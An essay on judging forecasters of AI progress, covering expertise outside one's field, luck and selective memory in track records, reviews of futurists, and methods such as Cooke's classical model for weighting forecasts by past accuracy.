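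Ballantyne is most interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. When AI will be able to do most jobs is one of these, because the answer depends on machine learning, chip manufacturing, finance and the jobs themselves. Nearly everyone who answers it is therefore trespassing on another field: machine learning researchers on economics, economists on machine learning, and superforecasters on both. Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other fields or become much less confident. The 2022 survey respondents would have done better if they had followed this advice, since they gave many milestones less than a 10% chance shortly before AI reached them.

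Nathan Ballantyne argues that experts who trespass on another field can't carry their skills over as easily as people think. In a 1941 experiment, boys at a Cincinnati school shot at an underwater target, which looked closer to the surface than it was. The boys who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target was moved to a new depth. Similarly, superforecasters had plenty of practice at forecasting, but in 2022 many of them hadn't learned how benchmark scores tend to rise.

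In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers are justified more often than most philosophers allow, provided they know when to defer and to whom. Their view helps with Kokotajlo's case, which is awkward for Ballantyne. Kokotajlo had trained in philosophy, so his 2021 essay looks like trespassing, yet it was among the best forecasts of its time. Ballantyne could answer that Kokotajlo had learned enough about AI to stop being a trespasser. That may well be true, but readers can't use the theory to choose a forecaster if the only proof that someone had learned enough is that their forecast succeeded.

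The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a better account of people like Kokotajlo. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) they argue that someone can master a field's language and judge its arguments by talking with its members for long enough, without doing the work themselves. They call this interactional expertise. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested himself by answering technical questions alongside one of them. Nine researchers in the field compared the two sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which came from the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

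Goldman similarly says that a person might count as an expert, in a weak sense, by knowing the evidence and what the leading researchers think of it. Cotra and Gwern fit both descriptions. Cotra, for example, revised her main forecast largely because of thought and conversation. But fluency doesn't guarantee good judgement, since other outsiders who could discuss language models in detail predicted that larger ones would be disappointing.

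### Why researchers expected slow progress

None of these theories explains why so many researchers erred in the same direction. Four narrower explanations might, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

One theory is that researchers expect slow progress because they see obstacles every day. The MATH benchmark team had seen a small model's scores fall when it wrote out its working. In the AI Impacts surveys, people who had just thought about particular jobs gave much later dates for full automation. But psychologists have usually found the opposite. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that people are often good at estimating how long other people's projects will take, but tend to expect to finish their own too soon. The researchers trying to build general AI also gave earlier dates than their colleagues. Daily obstacles may make people pessimistic about other people's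 methods and optimistic about their own, but this is only a guess.

Memory of past hype is the explanation with the best historical evidence. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that it could not foresee useful machine translation of scientific texts, and the American government cancelled its funding for the work. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of crackpottery". When investment returned in the early 1980s, some older researchers warned younger ones against promising too much.

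These examples come from the 1970s and 1980s, and it is harder to show that the same memory influenced people surveyed after 2016. If it did, older people might give later dates, but in AI Impacts' collection of predictions, age had almost no correlation with how long people expected to wait (r = −0.017). This is a weak test, because not everyone in the collection was a researcher and young researchers could have learned caution from their teachers. Matthews recalls a related bias from his years as a sceptic. He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but anything that sounded like futurism struck him as frivolous, and he suspects that much of academia feels the same way.

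Another explanation is that universities reward new ideas, so academics had little reason to believe that larger budgets would be enough. This is plausible, and the drug studies show that conclusions can vary with who funds the research. Most of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 also thought their field focused too much on scale. But they could have had good scientific reasons for thinking so, and their answers don't distinguish those reasons from self-interest. A better test would compare the same people's forecasts before and after they moved from a university to an AI company.

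Finally, researchers may have paid too little attention to how fast spending was growing. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner studied spending and forecast it fairly well, while Gwern understood scaling but didn't expect companies to pay for it. This suggests that someone can understand the technology without being able to predict investment in it. But the surveyed researchers' dates don't show how much they had considered budgets, so this explanation of their errors is only plausible. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Cotra was roughly right about spending and her first median was still in the 2050s.

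### How much technical knowledge helped

Technical knowledge was still of some use. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament. Neither group had much practice at forecasting AI, and the superforecasters were better trained in forecasting generally, so the experts most likely did better because they knew the technology.

Optimism may account for part of it, since the climate experts in the same tournament expected too much of their technologies. After a year of practice on AI questions, the superforecasters came to expect faster progress than the experts did on some of them, which fits Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on feedback. Technical knowledge seems to have been most useful while forecasters had few past results to learn from.

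Each theory fits some of the cases and fails on others.

| Theory | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needs regular patterns and good feedback | OpenAI's early belief in scaling; researchers' poor dates for human-level AI | LeCun ran a large laboratory and still doubted scaling |
| Specialists forecast no better than other informed people | Machine learning experts did no better than economists in METR's trial | Domain experts beat superforecasters on AI in 2022 |
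| People with one big idea forecast worse | Marcus and Zitron | Sutton and Sutskever |
| Track records are the best evidence | Cotra's repeated success with benchmarks | Superforecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated AI |
| Experts are unreliable outside their own field | Hinton on radiologists | Kokotajlo, who had trained in philosophy |
| Outsiders can learn to judge a field by talking to its members | Cotra and Kokotajlo | Well-informed outsiders who expected larger models to disappoint |

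## Luck and selective memory

Track records are probably the best evidence about forecasters, but most people remember only the striking successes. A journalist who wants to explain a surprising event looks for someone who predicted it, not for people whose equally bold predictions failed. A famous success is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

### How many correct predictions luck produces

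Suppose 1,000 people each make a bold prediction that has a 2% chance of coming true. About 20 of them will be right, even if none of them has any skill. Luu points out in a 2022 review of futurists that a single person who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right also has 20 successes to advertise.

Luck can also produce long winning streaks. Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, picked the winners of eight matches in a row at the 2010 World Cup. The journalist Dan Gardner notes that a coin would do as well one time in 256. Millions of people were also making predictions about the tournament, and if a million of them had guessed eight matches at random, nearly 4,000 would have had perfect records.

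Now suppose that 5% of the 1,000 forecasters do have skill and get half of their bold predictions right, while everyone else gets 2% right. The 50 skilled forecasters produce 25 hits and the other 950 produce 19. Of the 44 people who were right, 25 are skilled, so one hit raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 5% to about 57%.

A second correct prediction multiplies the odds by 25 again (50% divided by 2%), raising them from 25:19 to 625:19, or about 97%. This calculation assumes that the two predictions are independent, which they are not if both required language models to improve.

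These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of skill after one hit | After two hits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% are skilled and right half the time | 57% | 97% |
| 1% are skilled | 20% | 86% |
| 0.1% are skilled | 2% | 38% |
| 5% are skilled, but right only 10% of the time | 21% | 57% |
| 5% are skilled, but everyone made 20 predictions and the reader searched for hits | 14% | 47% |

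The last row is closest to how people usually find forecasters. An unskilled person who makes 20 bold predictions has a 33% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.98^20), and a skilled person is almost certain to have one. Finding a hit therefore multiplies the odds that the person is skilled by only about 3, instead of 25. Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI and mathematics drew praise after the proofs of 2026, but nobody has counted how many other investors' forecasts about AI failed.

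### Why bold forecasters can be worse than average

Those sums assume that skilled and unskilled people make bold predictions equally often. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that poor forecasters make them more often, so that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement. Extreme events are rare, and a forecaster who takes that into account seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to new evidence predict extreme events often, so they are more likely to have predicted the one that happens.

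Suppose inflation averages 2% and typically lands about one point away from that. Each year a forecaster gets a clue to the coming figure, and the clue is typically off by one point too. The best forecast is then halfway between 2% and the clue, but an overreacting forecaster repeats the clue.

One year inflation reaches 4.5%. The careful forecaster would have predicted more than 4% only if the clue was above 6%, which is unlikely, while the overreacting forecaster needed only a clue above 4%. The table assumes that inflation and the errors in the clues follow bell curves, and it adds a third person whose clue is typically off by only 0.3 points.

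| Forecaster | Chance of having predicted over 4% | Typical error over many years |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an ordinary clue | 7% | 0.7 points |
| Overreacts to an ordinary clue | 69% | 1.0 points |
| Careful, with a much better clue | 86% | 0.3 points |

The forecaster who overreacts is ten times as likely as the careful one to become famous for predicting high inflation, but is less accurate in general.

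Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The newspaper asked roughly 50 economists for predictions every six months, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. Economists who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to have larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53.

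*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst with the most extreme hits, at six, had the worst record in the survey. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

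A reviewer on the investment site Daily Speculations objected that three years of data is very little, and that people who stray far from the average will naturally have large errors. The first objection is serious, because all 50 economists were predicting the same few outcomes, and their number doesn't make up for that. The second mostly restates the theory, in which boldness causes both the hits and the errors. But it does limit the conclusion, because among equally bold people, the ones who hit are still a better bet than the ones who missed.

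Denrell also says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill, whereas the calculation above gave a 97% chance of skill. With the same hit rates, he would be right only if fewer than about one forecaster in 600 were skilled. Skill may be that rare in forecasting inflation, where everyone sees much the same data.

He doesn't apply the result to the Olympic 100 metres, which nobody wins by luck, because reaching the race already takes great ability. He also exempts Nate Silver, who correctly predicted all 50 states in the 2012 American presidential election, because Silver mostly agreed with other forecasters, but was more precise.

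AI forecasting may be an exception for two further reasons. First, some people, like the third forecaster in the table, had much better information. OpenAI's researchers had measured how loss fell with scale, so their confidence in 2020 may not have been an overreaction. Second, the theory works best when the consensus is right on average, and in 2021 and 2022 forecasters' predictions were far too low on several language-model benchmarks at once. Anyone who overreacted to GPT-3 would have had more hits and smaller errors on those questions without reasoning better than the careful forecasters.

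Denrell and Fang's warning applies more clearly to what happens after the success. The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for predicting the financial crisis of 2008. Econlib lists what he said next. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it ended the year just under $80. In March he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600, and it closed the year above 1,115. (A critic's list of misses isn't a full record either.)

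### The advantage of predicting little change

The opposite distortion favours people who expect nothing much to happen, and how much it favours them depends on the mix of questions.

Two more invented forecasters each answer 100 questions about possible big changes. The cautious one gives every change a 2% chance. The alert one gives 60% to the changes that do happen, but also 25% to the ones that don't.

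| Big changes among the 100 questions | Cautious forecaster's Brier score | Alert forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.192 | 0.082 |

The cautious forecaster wins on the first list and loses badly on the second, although neither forecaster has changed their method. The lead switches when a list includes about seven big changes. Whoever writes the questions therefore has a large influence on who looks good, and the cautious forecaster's score is almost no evidence of whether they would notice a big change coming.

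Economists had predicted none of the 62 national recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before, according to Naked Capitalism (2014). Once they knew how bad the crisis was, they predicted eight for 2010 and got three right. Predicting growth is right for most countries in most years, but it failed in 2008 and 2009, when a warning would have been most useful.

The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets when Luu reviewed them. He mostly bets against people who expect something drastic. He had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left one month after the deadline. Luu values these bets as a check on wild claims, but points out that this method can't identify a big change until it is already very likely.

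In AI, someone who had expected little change since 2021 would have done well on household robots and employment but terribly on mathematics and programming. Sam Altman said in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then, though he thought OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology. Whether a reviewer concludes that the sceptics won would therefore depend on whether the questions were mainly about jobs or benchmarks. Readers need to know which questions each forecaster's record covers before comparing averages.

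### Outsiders who were confident and wrong

Kokotajlo and Gwern are easy to remember because their main ideas proved right. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects dated predictions about AI, lists many other people without research standing in machine learning who were just as confident and turned out to be wrong.

| Person | Background | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | Mathematician and science-fiction author | 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years |
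| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist | 1999: by 2019 computers would routinely pass the Turing test, which means passing for human in conversation |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Writer on AI risk | 2001: AI would begin improving itself rapidly between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 |
| Jeff Hawkins | Founder of Palm Computing | 2005: he would be surprised if genuinely intelligent machines took more than fifteen years |
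| Vinod Khosla | Investor | 2012: technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade |
| Masayoshi Son | Investor | 2017: computers would beat people on IQ tests within a year |

All six expected too much of AI, but other outsiders have expected too little. Ed Zitron, who also had no research standing, declared that AI could not get past its 2024 level.

The website can't show how often outsiders are wrong. It marks all 20 of its closed predictions as failures, so they seem to have been chosen because they failed. It also includes the 1970 quotation that Marvin Minsky denied. Marking every prediction right or wrong also hides how far off each one was. If superhuman AI arrives in 2030, Vinge will have been off by seven years on a forecast made 37 years in advance. The researchers surveyed in 2022, whose median for high-level machine intelligence was 2060, would have been off by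 much more, despite having far more evidence.

The list is more useful as a check on people who now have good reputations. Hans Moravec's 1998 dates look right, but in 1988 he was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Yudkowsky gets credit for expecting human-level AI sooner than Cotra did in 2020, but in 2001 he had also expected it sooner than it came. Someone who always says AI is ten or twenty years away will eventually be right, and readers can only detect this habit by checking the person's earlier forecasts.

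### Two reviews of futurists that reached different verdicts

Two large reviews were designed to avoid choosing people for their successful predictions. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored what they had written. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others were too vague to score or predicted too far ahead. Luu concluded that the futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood.

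Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* came to a much more favorable conclusion the same year. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He hired the consultancy Arb Research to study Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because people remember them for their fiction and not for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions about events at least thirty years away.

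| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous group | Share right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the percentages that exclude the ambiguous group. Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. But counting the whole group as failures lowers the scores by only four to nine points, so the exclusion explains little of the difference between the two reviews.

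How each review defined a prediction probably matters more. Arb counted a statement that something "may well" happen as right, and it gave credit for saying that a trend already under way would continue. Luu would have thrown out many of these. The reviews also covered different people, and a novelist musing about the future may make safer claims than a professional futurist promoting a theory.

Kurzweil is the only person both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, and they disagree about the same data. Volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of all the individual votes, 12% were "true". Luu instead averaged the votes on each prediction and found that only three of the 105, or 3%, were rated true on average. Luu's method is better here because volunteers skipped questions as they liked, so pooling the votes gives more weight to the predictions that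 more people rated. By either count, Kurzweil was usually wrong about 2019. Karnofsky still calls Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because his forecasts for 2009 did better.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky wanted to know whether anyone can say something interesting about the distant future and have a reasonable chance of being right. For that purpose a 40% success rate is encouraging, provided the predictions were hard, though he admits there is no numerical standard for this. Arb did rate difficulty, and on the hardest predictions Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Luu wanted to know whose methods deserve trust. Luu points out that several of Kurzweil's hits were dull, such as his prediction that the economy would not collapse, and dull hits are no evidence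 for a bold theory.

Karnofsky also argues that modern AI forecasts should do better than the novelists did, because people now spend thousands of hours on them and state probabilities. Luu replied that probabilities add little if the model's whole result depends on a guess, and gave Cotra's biological anchors report as an example. Luu was right that the report depended on a guess, but he suspected Cotra's figure for the cost of computing, and her figure for algorithmic progress was the one that turned out to be wrong.

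The people Luu found to be accurate knew their subjects deeply. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions about technology right, and Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft in the 1990s. Luu chose them from memory, because of their good records, and acknowledges the risk of bias. Yegge is the stronger case because he kept being right after Luu noticed him, and nobody picked those later predictions for their outcomes. Deep knowledge did not guarantee accuracy, however. Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft, had access to information as good as Gates's, but he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

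### Hindsight bias and vague predictions

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once you know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. It makes people who missed an event look foolish and people who predicted it look as if they had good reasons. Denrell gives the example of people who thought Elvis Presley or the Beatles would fail. Their judgement was probably sensible on the evidence they had, and anyone who predicted the Beatles would outsell everybody would have been right without good grounds.

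The same bias can affect judgements about the scaling dispute. In a 2022 survey, 17% of language researchers accepted the strong claim about scaling. If they were asked now what they believed then, more than 17% would probably remember having accepted it.

Hindsight can also distort a careful review. Arb's raters could already know whether a prediction had come true when they judged how difficult it had been. A correct prediction about video phones seems less daring to someone who owns one, so Asimov may have deserved more credit for difficulty than he got.

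Vague predictions make the problem worse, because readers can fit them to whatever happened. Some people say that the designer Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin. Luu listened to the interview they cite, in which Fuller thinks wealth can only increase and expects an accounting system that measures it by energy. The only resemblance is that mining Bitcoin uses energy. Other forecasters move the date. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and when they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

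Richard Sutton's undated essay about computing power is a less extreme example from AI. It would have looked just as prophetic if today's AI had come from game-playing programs instead of language models.

### What a fair sample would contain

A fair sample would include everyone who made a dated forecast on a question before anyone knew the outcome. Surveys and tournaments come close, because the organisers record each person's answer in advance and can't drop the people who do badly. The AI Digest survey is better evidence of the AI safety community's skill than Kokotajlo's famous essay, even though the essay was more impressive. The survey includes people who guessed badly, and its median forecasts for benchmarks were still good.

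The equivalent for one forecaster is a complete public list. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them. The report grades its own predictions, but it gives a reason for each verdict and shows the result both with and without half credit for near misses. A reader who agrees with Luu about near misses can use the figure without half credit.

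Few people keep such lists, and making one for somebody else is slow. Arb's review took one person about eight weeks. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether a language model could do part of the work. Given one newspaper article by Asimov, OpenAI's o1 found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. One article is a tiny test, and newer models would probably do better. But Arb spent five of the eight weeks collecting the texts, which Spicer expected to remain slow.

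Even a perfect archive of published predictions would leave out everyone who never published one. AI Impacts found that people who publish predictions about human-level AI tend to give earlier dates than similar people do in surveys, so the archive would lean towards early dates. To include the majority who don't publish, researchers have to ask them before the event.

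## Turning a track record into a weight

A forecaster's weight is their share of influence when a reader combines several forecasts. Suppose domain experts give an event a 60% chance and superforecasters give it 20%. The combined forecast is 40% if the two groups get equal weight, and 52% if the experts get 80% of the weight. Track records are a better basis for these weights than credentials, but people who forecast AI have few resolved questions, and many of those depend on a common cause.

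### Likelihood ratios from the 2022 tournament

For the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures give these likelihood ratios between experts and superforecasters.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
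| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. A reader who started with no preference should then be more than 98% confident in the experts' picture of AI.

But all four outcomes may reflect one surprise, that AI progressed faster than expected. In that case the reader has one piece of evidence, measured four times. The geometric mean of the four ratios is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, which justifies only 74% confidence in the experts. Complete dependence could also mean that any AI good enough for Olympiad gold was bound to reach the other three scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold, and the ratio is 3.7.

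For the cases in between, a rule of thumb from statistics is that n questions with pairwise correlation ρ count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation | Independent questions the four are worth | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of the apparent evidence. The combined forecast changes less. If the experts say 60% and the superforecasters say 20%, weighting the experts 65 to 1 gives a combined forecast of 59%, while weighting them 2.8 to 1 gives 50%.

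### How far benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI compared how AI models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two tests of mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

One explanation is that a single underlying ability drives most scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds this assumption into a formula:

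score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. When C equals D, the score is 50%. Suppose α is 1 and a forecaster underestimates the best model's capability by one unit. That one mistake makes their forecasts too low on every benchmark. A score they forecast at 12% comes in at 27%, and one they forecast at 50% comes in at 73%.

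Real scores fit this picture only partly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker component picks out models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Other researchers have found one factor or three, and *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changes in which models people test and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

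Scores could also rise together without any common ability, because developers work on everything at once. Epoch AI calls this possibility "contingent" and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which improving a model at anything improves it at everything. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The difference matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, since an unexpected jump in spending would raise many scores in either case.

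These correlations compare models, but a reader weighing forecasters needs the correlation between surprises, such as whether faster progress than expected on MATH went with faster progress than expected on QuALITY. Epoch AI warns that its data include models released years apart, and later models beat earlier ones on almost any test, as everyone in the tournament expected. If the correlation between surprises was between 0.3 and 0.7, the ratio is between about 4 and 9, and a reader who began with no preference should put 80–90% on the experts.

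### Choosing the questions after seeing the results

Even that range is too favorable to the experts, because it uses four questions chosen after their answers were known. Over all 38 resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A reader who looked only at the questions on hydrogen prices and carbon capture would have given the superforecasters more weight.

Someone who wants a forecast about AI has good reason to look at AI questions. But the 38 included other measures of AI progress besides these four, and a fair test would settle which ones count before anyone sees the results. The tournament still offers such tests. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does,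 the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in favor of the experts. If he doesn't, it will be 99 to 91 in favor of the superforecasters, which is hardly any evidence.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that if a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, people who correctly say 2% will typically look worse for about 50 years than people who say roughly zero. Likelihood ratios penalise the 2% forecaster less than accuracy scores do. Against a rival who says 0.1%, twenty years without a catastrophe would count against the 2% forecaster by only about 1.5 to 1, while a single catastrophe would count in their favour by 20 to 1.

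### Averages and medians

The simplest way to combine probability forecasts is to ignore track records, give everyone the same weight, and take the mean or the median. If three people say 5%, 10% and 60%, the mean is 25% and the median is 10%. A lone dissenter has little effect on the median, which is useful if that person is a crank but loses information if they have noticed something the others missed.

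Forecasts of dates and quantities need more care to combine. Suppose one forecaster is 90% sure that some AI milestone will come between 2028 and 2030, and another is 90% sure that it will come between 2060 and 2070. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2044 to 2050, a period in which neither expects it. It is better to average the probabilities they give to each year, so that both periods remain likely. AI Impacts similarly averages its respondents' probability curves instead of their dates.

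*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared averaging experts' best guesses with combining their full probability distributions. In one case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their best guesses was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the correct answer, 200. Across 570 such predictions, the error from averaging best guesses was typically 1.46 times the error from combining the full distributions with equal weights.

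### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, helped develop the best-known method for weighting experts by performance in the 1980s. Governments and companies have since used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, complain that expert panels usually ask the public to trust their credentials instead of their records. The classical model, as they call it, works like this:

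1. Experts answer the questions of interest along with a set of calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. She should expect the true value to fall below the first 5% of the time and above the last 5% of the time.
3. The analyst works out how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do as badly as she did. This is her statistical accuracy score.
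4. The analyst gives her a second score for information, which is higher when her ranges are narrower.
5. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten calibration questions. If she is well calibrated, about one true value should fall outside its range. Three or more would fall outside about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more about 0.2%.

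The full calculation uses all four intervals that the percentiles create, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If sᵢ is the share that fell into each interval, pᵢ the share that should have, and N the number of questions, the analyst computes

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and looks up how often chance alone would produce a number that large (using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). An expert whose ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 into the intervals scores 0.83. One whose values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002.

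Information matters much less than statistical accuracy because it typically varies between experts by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy varies by factors of hundreds or thousands. Even with three times the information score, the second expert would get less than 1% of the weight, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by sounding precise.

Correlated questions make this method harder to apply to AI. In Steinhardt's contest, two of the four benchmark results for 2022 fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four about 5% of the time. But both misses were about language models, so the score would count one error twice. An analyst could reduce this problem by adding calibration questions about robots, chip prices, revenue and regulation, though the score would then be a weaker measure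 of skill at forecasting language models.

### Contribution weights

Cooke's method scores each expert alone. The psychologists David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed scoring people by their contribution to the group instead. A person's contribution is how much worse the Brier score of the group's average forecast gets when that person is left out. People with positive contributions get weights in proportion to them, and everyone else gets a weight of zero.

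This can reward a person with a worse record who thinks differently. Here are three invented forecasters, two of whom always agree.

| Question | Outcome | Pia | Quinn | Ravi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Brier score | | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Ravi has the worst score, but removing him from the average of all three forecasts worsens its score from 0.131 to 0.17. Removing Pia instead improves it slightly, to 0.128, because Quinn already supplies everything she knows. Ravi therefore gets all the weight.

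That would be a mistake here, because Ravi alone scores 0.18, worse than the simple average. With only three people and three questions, the method adjusts the weights too much. It needs a large group and many questions. Budescu and Chen found that, on forecasts of current events from such a group, it beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. The method is appealing for AI because so many forecasters share sources and assumptions.

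### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. This test favors performance weights because it scores them on the same questions used to set them.

Cooke and his co-authors later ran a harder test on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for different splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically 1.63 times as high. The gain came from narrower ranges. Performance weights did slightly worse on statistical accuracy alone, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

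They also tested whether differences between experts are only luck. If they are, shuffling the answers at random among a panel's members should produce equally large gaps between the best and the worst. It didn't, and the odds against such gaps arising by chance were at least a million to one. So some experts are better than others at this, and a few calibration questions can often identify them.

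The improvement depends on how accurate the best expert is. Performance weights scored 2.1 times as well as equal weights where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as well where it was below 0.5. Earlier tests gave mixed results. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, found that combining experts with either kind of weight did significantly better than relying on the best one alone. Cooke has an interest in his own method succeeding, although he has put the data online for others to check.

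In tournaments between AI forecasting programs, known as bots, groups with many weak members did worse than small groups of good ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest that Metaculus runs between bots and ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros. A score of zero means the bots and the Pros did equally well. The ten best bots together scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Metaculus's analysis of the spring contest found that the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten good bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50.

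The safest way to use track records for AI forecasts is probably to drop the people whose records are clearly bad and weight the rest about equally. Cooke's experts answered questions on a wide range of facts from their field, whereas forecasting ten AI benchmarks may amount to little more than one independent test.

### Correcting a group that has been too slow

If a group has expected milestones later than they arrived, a reader could move its forecast dates earlier instead of giving the group less weight. If past milestones arrived in half the time the group expected, a forecast of ten years becomes five. This would have improved most panels' forecasts of benchmarks since 2021, but it is easy to overdo.

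The first danger is ignoring milestones that haven't happened yet. Suppose a panel predicted that each of ten milestones would take five years. Two years later, three have happened, after 18 months on average. Judging by those three alone, milestones take 30% of the predicted time. But at that rate all ten should have happened by now, and seven have not. Lists of forecasts that AI has overtaken, including those in this debate, include only milestones that arrived early, so any correction based on them alone will be too large.

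The group may also have corrected itself already. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel moved their dates a long way between 2025 and 2026, and a reader who shifts them again by the 2022 error would correct for the same mistake twice. Todd corrected his own forecasts in this way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress continued at the faster rate, and he writes that his forecasts improved once he stopped doing this. But his revenue forecast may now be too high. He expected leading AI companies to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in July.

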